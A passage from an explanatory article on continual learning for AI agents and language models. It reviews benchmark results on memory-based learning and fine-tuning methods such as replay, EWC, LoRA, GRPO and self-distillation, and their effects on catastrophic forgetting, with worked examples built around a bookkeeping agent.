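A learner has to keep what still applies, which researchers call stability, and change what doesn't, which they call plasticity. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by looking at the points where a series of tasks changes, such as when the database migrates or a new poker opponent sits down. On the first task after a change, the agent has only its older experience to go on, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gain on the remaining tasks as plasticity, because the agent has by then seen some of the new conditions.

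In the invented example, suppose the company switches to new accounting software at the start of month 3. Months 1 and 3 are then the first under their conditions, with an average gain of 0.05, and months 2 and 4 have an average gain of 0.25. Each pair is half of the series, and the room for improvement is 0.50:

- stability = 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 5%
- plasticity = 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 25%

Together they make up the normalised gain of 30%. A long series with few changes has few first tasks, so the weighting will count most of its gain as plasticity even if the agent forgets nothing.

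The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest stability term but adapted less well to new conditions. Plain context and Claude Code adapted faster. ACE, and plain context with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, so nearly all their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

In some runs, agents failed to use evidence they had already seen. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and inferred that it had overestimated sales of king-size beds in New York, so it changed its forecast to about 230 a year for five years. When its next score was 0.936, it inferred that it had underestimated the same beds and forecast growth from 321 to 580. It was reacting to the latest result and ignoring years of evidence about the trend. In the disease task, an agent in its fifteenth study had to estimate survival for 28 patient groups that the study did not cover. It had seen relevant data in earlier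 studies, but it dismissed these groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

A better database would not have fixed either of these failures. The forecaster needed a better rule for weighing new evidence against old, and the disease analyst failed to apply information it already had.

### When a lesson spreads too far

A good lesson can also do harm when applied to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues measured this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (2026) with an agent that repairs short programs. The programs fall into families by type of mistake, such as errors at the boundaries of a range or in the order of a list. After each batch, a language model proposes a new written skill of 360 characters, and the system accepts it only if it passes tests on the current family and doesn't hurt performance on earlier ones.

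The researchers then compared two ways of using the same accepted skills. When the agent received the newest skill on every task, its average score across all families was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 it would have scored without learning anything. When it received each skill only for the family that had produced it, the average was 0.816. The skills were useful, but the tests used to accept them could not detect harm to families that had not appeared yet.

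In 27 further series with the families in random order, the agent with separate skills beat the agent that never learned by 0.055 on average. But it had a label for each program's family, and real invoices have no such labels. When the system had to choose a skill by matching text instead, it scored 0.026 lower than with the labels, a modest loss, though the families in this test were few and distinct.

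How much a memory system can help also depends on how the tasks relate to each other. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences built so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or workflows would be useful again. The tasks covered coding, research and language understanding. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new lessons on the constructed sequences, but hardly differed on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes lowered the score. A finding that memory doesn't help may therefore mean that the system failed to learn, or that the tasks offered little to learn.

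### Faster, but not better

An experienced bookkeeper might finish the monthly close in half the time but make as many mistakes as before. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five agents working through a series of machine-learning problems. The agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and submit predictions. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, and the other started every problem from scratch.

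A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with experience than without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.8 points lower.

The study's main measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the full 30 minutes and counted as zero until the first valid submission. By this measure, all five agents improved with experience, from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also submitted its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with experience. If that solution scored 70 points, the earlier start alone would add about 21 points, so it could account for most of Kimi K3's gain. An agent can start sooner because it knows how to load the data and format a submission,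 without being any better at research.

Qin and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the lessons from that of everything else that carries over, such as reusable code. They gave agents either relevant insights written by an agent, shuffled insights, or no insights. Relevant insights changed what the agents tried first and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final result.

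Speed benefits a company that pays by the token, and it would be unfair to expect a higher final score on a problem that a fresh agent can solve well in 30 minutes. But the study makes gains in Continual Learning Bench harder to interpret, because the benchmark's database and bug-fixing scores also reward agents for taking fewer steps.

### Ten rounds of a board game

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests models in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* by having each one play the same board game ten times. Players explore a wilderness, build a deck of cards and pursue up to 21 objectives over five in-game days. A game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. The final score is the better of the last two games. The scaffold compacts the history several times per game, so the model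 must rely on its notes for specific information.

At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI found little sign of learning. Scores stayed roughly flat from game to game and well below an expert's. Epoch AI then added a comparison with runs of only two games, which left the model no time to practise. Both conditions use the better of two games, so the longer runs get no extra chances at a lucky score. At first, the longer runs scored about the same as the two-game runs or even lower.

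That result is out of date. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. Epoch AI had chosen not to make models reorganise their notes or to warn them before compaction, so most of the change probably came from the models, which Epoch AI observed taking better notes. This matters for the dispute about engineering because a learning ability that depends on notes can improve with a better model, without any new learning mechanism.

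The improvement also has limits. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect for its cost. An experienced person may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. If agents stop improving after ten, they are still learning differently from a person, even though some of their scores are similar. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best human, who completed all 21 objectives.

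Part of Astra's success came from a card that lets a player skip much of the planning around travel and fatigue. The best human player used it too. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of a single trick.

The scaffold also affects the result. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the scaffold compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its window. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction. Each difference amounts to more than two objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice. Epoch AI hired Generality Labs to review its benchmarks, and the audit of the first version found that the setup held models back. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in place, so the auditors suggested having them reorganise the notes regularly.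 Epoch AI agrees that the test probably understates how much models can learn.

### The banking agent that learned from corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a much more impressive result. An agent with frozen weights and a memory store succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same agent without the store. The authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, but they have released their test software and data.

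The agent handles 97 banking requests from a simulated customer and must leave a database in the correct final state. It isn't given the rules and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. It can search them even without the memory store, so the baseline for judging the store is an agent with ordinary retrieval, not one without access to the rules.

Each request comes up four times, with all 97 requests in each round before the next begins. After a conversation, the agent writes one lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it learns only whether it succeeded. In another, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the average success rate over the four rounds:

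| Model | No memory | Told whether it succeeded | Also given the correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

The 2.6-fold increase is from 6.4% to 17.0%, and it looks large partly because the starting score is so low. With the formula from Continual Learning Bench and a maximum of 100%, the normalised gain is 10.6 / 93.6, or about 11%. For Sonnet 5 it is 14.9 / 75.2, or about 20%. Both are below the 25.4% that Asawa and colleagues describe as leaving much to learn. The scores come from different jobs, so they don't provide a ranking, but the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

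The test repeats the same requests, which makes learning easier. With the correct actions, Mistral Large solved 9 requests in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Tablan and colleagues argue that this is more than storing answers, because the customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent must recognise when a rule applies, and because a store built by one model also helps another. With the store that Sonnet 5 had built, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time, more than Sonnet 5 managed without memory. That is good evidence that the lessons make sense outside the conversation that produced them, but Mistral Large faced the same 97 requests, so it doesn't show that they help with other problems.

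The first round is a better test of whether lessons help with unfamiliar requests, because by the later requests the agent's store already held lessons from the earlier ones. If those lessons had helped, the agent would have done better in this round than it did without memory. Mistral Large solved 9 requests with memory and 6 without, and Sonnet 5 solved 26 with memory and 22 without, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suspect that each request depends on its own rule, so there may have been little to transfer. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that ordinary sequences often contain little that memory can reuse.

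Feedback made a large difference. Mistral Large gained 3.9 percentage points when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 10.6 when it also received the correct actions. Agents in Continual Learning Bench mostly get a score or an error message and have to work out the reason themselves. In the disease task, they do not even get a score. Feedback also helps within a single job. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of 600 professional assignments, detailed feedback and a second attempt raised agents' pass rate by a median of 5.3 points. Agents kept their memory in both conditions, so the gain reflects the feedback and second attempt, not experience.

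Bookkeeping is well suited to learning on the job, since an accountant corrects the bookkeeper's mistakes and the same suppliers send invoices every month. An agent could improve at much of this job without being able to generalise, but it would still make errors with rules it had already learned. When Mistral Large had corrections to learn from, it failed about a third of the requests it had solved in one round when they were repeated in the next. Sonnet 5, the stronger model, failed about a sixth.

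The two studies also differ in what they compare memory with. Tablan and colleagues compare it with no memory. Continual Learning Bench makes that comparison too, and every system came out ahead, but its disappointing result for memory systems comes from comparing them with plain context. Tablan and colleagues did not run their agent with the full record of its earlier conversations and corrections, so nobody knows whether the written rules would have done better than that record.

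## What goes wrong when a model keeps training on new experience?

The agents in these tests learned through notes, rules and old conversations while their weights stayed fixed. A developer could instead keep training the model on the accountant's corrections, so that the lessons end up in the weights and take up no room in the context window. The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, which runs the ordinary training procedure a little longer on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can make the model worse at things it could do before.

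### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose it decides whether a document belongs in the ledger. The first input is 1 if the document comes from the van dealer, and the second is 1 if it is only a quote. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

answer = w₁ × (from the dealer) + w₂ × (a quote)

An answer of 1 means "enter it" and 0 means "leave it out". After each example, training adjusts the weights:

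change in weights = learning rate × (target − answer) × input

The learning rate sets the size of the steps. A weight whose input is 0 does not change.

Lesson A is an invoice from the dealer, with input (1, 0) and target 1. Both weights start at 0, and training raises w₁ until the answer is 1, which gives weights of (1, 0). Lesson B is a quote from the dealer, with input (1, 1) and target 0. With the current weights, the model answers 1. Because both inputs are 1, training lowers both weights equally until the answer reaches 0, at weights of (0.5, −0.5). The model's answer to the invoice has now fallen from 1 to 0.5, although its target is still 1.

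With weights of (1, −1), the model would get both right, answering 1 for the invoice and 0 for the quote. Training on B alone stops at (0.5, −0.5) because those weights already give the right answer to B.

Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, reaches the better solution. Training on A again moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and another round of B moves them to (0.75, −0.75). If the developer keeps alternating, the answers to A after successive rounds of B are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The error halves each time, and the weights approach (1, −1).

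Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect in a network whose weights each serve many purposes. Researchers disagree about how badly it affects large language models. Hou and colleagues describe a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined during repeated fine-tuning, and the larger models declined more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models forget less than small ones. Developers already train assistants in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. These claims are compatible, since developers design those stages carefully and a careless update can still do damage.

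Some forgetting is also less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues discuss "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it properly to the task. This loss is recoverable, and keeping the network's lowest layers fixed largely prevents it.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units get stuck outputting zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training makes that input negative for every example, no error signal passes through the unit, so its incoming weights stop changing and the network has one fewer unit to learn with.

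Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a small share of the least useful units. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights, so it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb the network's current answers. With this change, the networks kept their ability to learn.

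Those networks were small and had no pretraining. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that standard features of language models, such as layer normalisation and weight decay, can greatly reduce loss of plasticity. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and weight decay keeps the weights from growing too large. Some researchers also think the abrupt switches between tasks in such experiments exaggerate the problem. The imaginary bookkeeper's transactions would mostly resemble earlier ones, but an agent that trained on each of the 1,000 a month would reach 2,000 updates in two months.

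A developer can prevent all forgetting by freezing the weights, but then the model learns nothing. Large, fast updates teach it a lot but put more of its old abilities at risk. This is the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and most remedies try to reduce how much the model forgets for a given amount of learning.

### Work rarely supplies clean lessons

In the two-weight model, every example came with the right answer. But at work, if the business owner leaves an entry unchanged, she may agree with it or may not have looked at it. An audit may uncover a mistake nine months later, with no record of which decision caused it. Transformer points out that real-world data doesn't come sorted into sets or marked to show where one subject ends and the next begins.

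Feedback can also be malicious. Transformer warns that if every message altered the weights, bad actors could easily teach a model to be racist. A dishonest supplier could similarly keep telling the bookkeeper that the supplier's invoices need no approval.

Most of the experiments below avoid this difficulty because the researchers supply correct answers or an automatic test. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that rewards are often unavailable or hard to specify in real settings, and they leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work.

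### Rehearsing old material

Replay works in large models too. To train a pretrained model on new text, Hou and colleagues raise the learning rate again and mix in a small amount of the original training text. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new text and performed almost as well as before on the old.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually does not have the model's original training data. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used text generated by the model as a substitute, because a language model can produce text that resembles its training data. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model if its predictions on that text changed. This nearly eliminated forgetting and allowed fast training at a high learning rate. But it could not help a model with little capacity left, because such a model had to overwrite old knowledge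 to store anything new.

Replay also takes more computation as experience accumulates, an objection that *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) raises. If the bookkeeper trained every month on all its records so far, it would process 78 months' worth of records in the first year instead of 12. Rehearsing a small sample takes less computation, but the sample may leave out a transaction that comes up only once a year.

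### Protecting weights or adding new ones

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

loss = loss on B + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²

Here wᵢ\* is the value of weight i after lesson A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in that weight alters the model's predictions on A.

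In the two-weight model, the invoice used only the first input, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The penalty holds w₁ at 1 and lets w₂ fall to −1. EWC therefore reaches (1, −1) without training on the invoice again.

EWC fails if the lessons come in the opposite order. Weights of (0, 0) already give the right answer for the quote, and both inputs were active, so F is 1 for both weights. When the invoice arrives, the penalty resists any change to either weight. With λ = 1 and the loss equal to half the squared error, training ends at (0.5, 0), and the model answers 0.5 to both documents. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would not have affected the quote, but a single importance score for each weight does not record that. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that EWC uses only these separate scores, the diagonal of the Fisher information. The full table of interactions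 between weights would be far too large for a modern network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on up to ten Atari games, with networks that were tiny by current standards.

An adapter keeps the old weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones beside them. In LoRA, the common kind, a layer's table of weights W becomes W + UV, where U and V are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

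But while the adapter is on, it can change any of the model's answers, so it can still degrade old skills. If the developer keeps training the same adapter, new lessons can also overwrite earlier ones. Separate adapters for payroll and tax would avoid this, but the scaffold would have to pick the right one each time. Lin and colleagues add that LoRA tends to learn less as well as forget less, because it provides so little new capacity.

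Their own method, sparse memory finetuning, provides more capacity but changes only a tiny part of it at a time. They replace one layer of the network with a memory of a million slots, each holding trainable weights. For each token, the model looks up 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing those would affect everything the model writes. The method therefore scores every slot by how specific it is to the new material:

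score = (share of this batch's lookups) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot with 10% of the new lookups that was used in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0, since log 1 is 0. A slot with 4% of the new lookups that was used in only nine ordinary batches scores about 0.18. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, for instance the top 500. The equivalent in the two-weight model would be to change only w₂, the weight specific to quotes, which leads directly to (1, −1).

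Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions then fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates also taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods did. When the researchers tried a range of settings for each method, sparse updates still gave the best combinations of learning and retention.

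The original experiment required a model pretrained with the memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing pretrained models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting. Facts are an easy case because each one can be stored in a few slots. Better judgement about unfamiliar invoices may be harder to isolate.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

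Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as an accountant or a stronger model. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just generated itself.

The best-known on-policy method for language models is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic check gives every attempt a reward. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the group's average:

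advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group

If one of four attempts to code an invoice is right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75, so training makes its tokens more likely. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25, so its tokens become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

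Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using a model with 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between scores on the new task and scores on unrelated tests. As the model learned the new task, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern.

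The researchers then looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets. The size of the change in the weights did not, and the two-weight model shows why it might not. The solution that forgets the invoice, (0.5, −0.5), is closer to the starting point of (1, 0) than the solution that remembers it. A better predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

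KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

For each possible answer, p is its probability under the original model and q its probability after training. If the original model answered "transport" 90% of the time and "equipment" 10%, and training changed both to 50%, the divergence would be about 0.37. If nothing changed, it would be 0. In the language-model experiments, this measure accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

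A smaller experiment helps explain GRPO's advantage. A network was shown handwritten digits and had to answer with any digit of the same parity, so every even digit was a correct answer for an even image. SFT trained it on arbitrary correct labels, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct labels it already tended to give. When the researchers chose SFT labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So SFT causes more forgetting when the answers it imposes differ unnecessarily from the model's own.

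*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion weights. In most cases, models trained with GRPO forgot little even without the explicit penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, because they learned from their own recent answers. Generating training answers once from the original model was not enough, but generating new ones from the current model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting. This takes less computation than generating them at every step.

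Other groups have found the same pattern. In *TSRL* (2026), an agent was trained on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simulated science experiments, one after another. It retained the earlier tasks best when trained with pure reinforcement learning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models forget little when they learn tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning, and much more when they learn them by supervised training. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reasoning models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning.

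Better retention can come with slower learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-weight model's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

### Turning a prompt into weights

A company may have examples of good work but no automatic check to provide rewards. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, SDFT, is meant for this case. It uses the same model as student and teacher:

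1. The student receives only the task, such as a van invoice to code, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher is a copy of the model that also has an expert's worked answer in its context window. For each token of the student's answer, it calculates which tokens it would have considered likely at that point.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The method trains what the model can do with an example in its context into the weights, so it no longer needs the example. The model with the example in its context acts as the teacher, and it is a good source of on-policy training data. On the tool task, the model succeeded 42% of the time without a worked answer and every time with one. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

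Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion weights on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each skill declined once training moved on. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After SDFT, it answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

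SDFT depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion weights and seven at 14 billion. This is encouraging for larger models, although the evidence covers only three sizes on one task. SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and takes four times as long. The student sometimes copies phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there is no text, and the method struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT favours plasticity because it treats the teacher as the complete solution, and proposes a milder target.

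Hübotter and colleagues apply the same idea to feedback in SDPO. The student makes an attempt, and the teacher is the same model with the feedback on that attempt in its context. Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on the model's code is "Don't include n." The teacher assigns a lower probability to the part of the code that set the end of the range. Training changes that part most, whereas GRPO would give every token of a failed attempt the same negative score.

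On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The model's average on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO, 41.8% with GRPO and 41.4% with SFT on the teacher's successful answers. Hübotter and colleagues present this as evidence that on-policy methods avoid catastrophic forgetting. But SFT lost only 2.1 points, so the experiment is better evidence that SDPO learns well than that it prevents forgetting. It also tested only one round of training rather than a sequence of them.

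### How much of the forgetting was bad tuning?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the claim that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. Researchers usually choose a learning rate by looking at the new task alone, as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did when they compared SDFT with SFT. In Joshi and colleagues' version of the tool task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples were enough for SFT to retain nine more points on older skills, while losing about one point on the new one.

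When they chose the settings of both methods by the sum of new and old scores, most of SDFT's advantage disappeared on two of three tasks. The model has 7 billion weights, and the figures are percentage points:

| New skill | Method | Gain on the new skill | Average loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry questions | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
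| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The bar exam is an important exception. If earlier abilities could drop by at most three points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the exam, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which matters to a company that cannot test dozens of settings for every update. With well-chosen settings, though, SFT learned all three skills in sequence without catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues could not exactly repeat the original three-skill sequence because the medical data was unavailable.

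The study particularly weakens the evidence from Chen and colleagues, who reported that a low learning rate reduced forgetting but could not match GRPO's performance on the new task. They compared only two learning rates, and Joshi and colleagues found a setting for the same 8-billion-weight model that matched GRPO on general-knowledge questions with almost no forgetting. *RL's Razor* had already compared the best trade-offs from many settings, so its evidence is harder to dismiss. On-policy training probably does help, but by less than the most dramatic comparisons suggest.

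Tuning an agent that learns on the job takes extra work, because the developer has to know which old abilities to check. Joshi and colleagues tested nine kinds of ability, from coding to refusing harmful requests. They found that testing three of them was enough to choose good settings, and that a simple search needed four training runs instead of 21. But neither the size of the weight changes nor the error on the new task showed which runs had caused catastrophic forgetting. A bookkeeping agent could therefore lose an ability that nobody thought to test, and its training records would look normal.

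### Models that write their own training material

Raw experience is often poor training material, so some methods have the model rewrite it first. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of things that follow from the passage. A temporary copy of the model trains on the list through a LoRA adapter and then answers questions without seeing the passage. If its score improves, reinforcement learning makes the original model more likely to write self-edits of that kind.

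After this training, the model gave correct answers 47.0% of the time, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. The self-edits also worked better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a second test, a 1-billion-weight model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose them. However, the researchers had picked the puzzles to be solvable and used only eight for the final test.

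SEAL addresses what a model should learn but not how it retains that knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL does not check whether a new edit damages earlier knowledge, so successive edits can overwrite it. *STABLE* proposes a gate that tests each edit and rejects or shrinks harmful ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues the work on self-edits with an 8-billion-weight model but still limits them to training data and settings.

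Cartridges, a 2025 method from Stanford researchers, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small key-value cache to stand in for a long document. The model first generates practice conversations about the document. Training then adjusts the cache until the model answers as it would with the whole text in its context. In the researchers' tests, the cache performed about as well as the full text and took up roughly 39 times less memory. New documents can't overwrite old ones, because each has its own cache. But the scaffold still has to choose which caches to load, so part of the retrieval problem remains, and training a cache takes far more computation than saving a file.

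### Updating weights while the model reads

In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting some of its weights during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, a December 2025 paper, applies this to long documents. The model directly attends only to recent text. As it reads, it trains on predicting each next token, so its weights store a compressed version of the earlier text. Its original training optimizes the starting weights so that these updates work well.

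Such a model with 3 billion weights benefited from longer text about as much as one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding an exact detail in the text, which a bookkeeper often has to do. The updates replace a long context, and the model returns to its original weights for each new document, so this is not yet learning over a career.

Hübotter and colleagues instead use test-time training on single problems. Their model repeatedly attempted a very hard programming question, receiving feedback and changing its weights after each attempt. It found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a continuing conversation. This could help with a difficult reconciliation, but the experiment tested whether the model could solve one question, not whether it kept what it learned for the next.

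Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger core model. The memory network changes its own weights when something surprising appears in the text, while the core stays frozen, as Transformer explains. Nested Learning, which Google researchers published in November 2025, extends the idea by treating a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Their demonstration design, Hope, updates some parts often to pick up recent details and others rarely to preserve older knowledge. The published tests, on language tasks and long texts, used models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The sleep framework of October 2026 continues this work at 8 billion weights.

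### How long were the tests?

The table gives the largest model and the longest sequence in the experiments above. The two figures often come from different tests.

| Method | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Small image networks | Thousands of pairs of pictures |
| Replay during further pretraining | 10 billion | One new body of text |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Small game-playing networks | Ten games |
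| LoRA, as a comparison | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages |
| GRPO and related methods | 8 billion | Three kinds of agent task |
| SDFT | 14 billion | Three skills |
| SFT tuned for retention | 14 billion | Three skills |
| SDPO | 8 billion | One task |
| SEAL and its follow-up | 8 billion | A series of passages |
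| Cartridges | 8 billion | Separate documents |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | One long text |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | Long texts |

None of these models has more than 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek's V3, an openly available model, has 671 billion. SDFT and SDPO both worked better with larger models, and Joshi and colleagues found the same benefits from tuning at 14 billion weights as at 7 billion, so size alone is not a reason to expect failure.

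The short sequences are a bigger gap. Sparse memory finetuning made many updates, but each taught a fact or a short passage. The experiments that taught whole skills to language models stopped after three skills. If the bookkeeper lost 2% of its earlier ability with every monthly update, a loss small enough to look negligible in most of these tests, it would retain about 78% after a year and 30% after five. Real losses might not compound this way, and replay could reverse some of them, but a sequence of three skills is too short to show which will happen.

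These experiments also mostly test whether a model can learn something new without losing something old, not whether learning one subject makes the next easier. A method could prevent all forgetting and still leave the model as slow to learn its tenth subject as its first. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies cumulative learning, where earlier subjects help with later ones, as the area where language models are still weakest.

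## Which kinds of learning can stay outside the weights?

Continued training can damage a model's old abilities, so a developer has reason to avoid it when the model can learn the same thing from text in its context window. Finding out when that is possible requires giving one model similar experience through training and through context, then comparing the results. Two studies from the second half of 2026 did this with small open models and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

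### How to score what carries over

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each method learned in stages, and after every stage the researchers could test it on all of them, including those still to come. Suppose a bookkeeping agent learns invoices, then payroll, then tax. These percentages are invented:

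| Last stage learned | Invoices | Payroll | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Invoices | 70 | 36 | 22 |
| Payroll | 64 | 60 | 30 |
| Tax | 58 | 55 | 50 |

If R(i, j) is the score on stage j after learning stage i, and K is the number of stages, the two measures are:

backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k = 2 to K

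Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier stage with the score just after the agent learned it. Invoices fell from 70 to 58 and payroll from 60 to 55, so the average is −8.5. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages improved the agent's score on a new stage before it trained on that stage. Payroll rose from 30 to 36 and tax from 20 to 30, so the average is 8.

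An agent that never learned anything would score zero on both measures, so they mean little without the scores for the stage the agent has just learned.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

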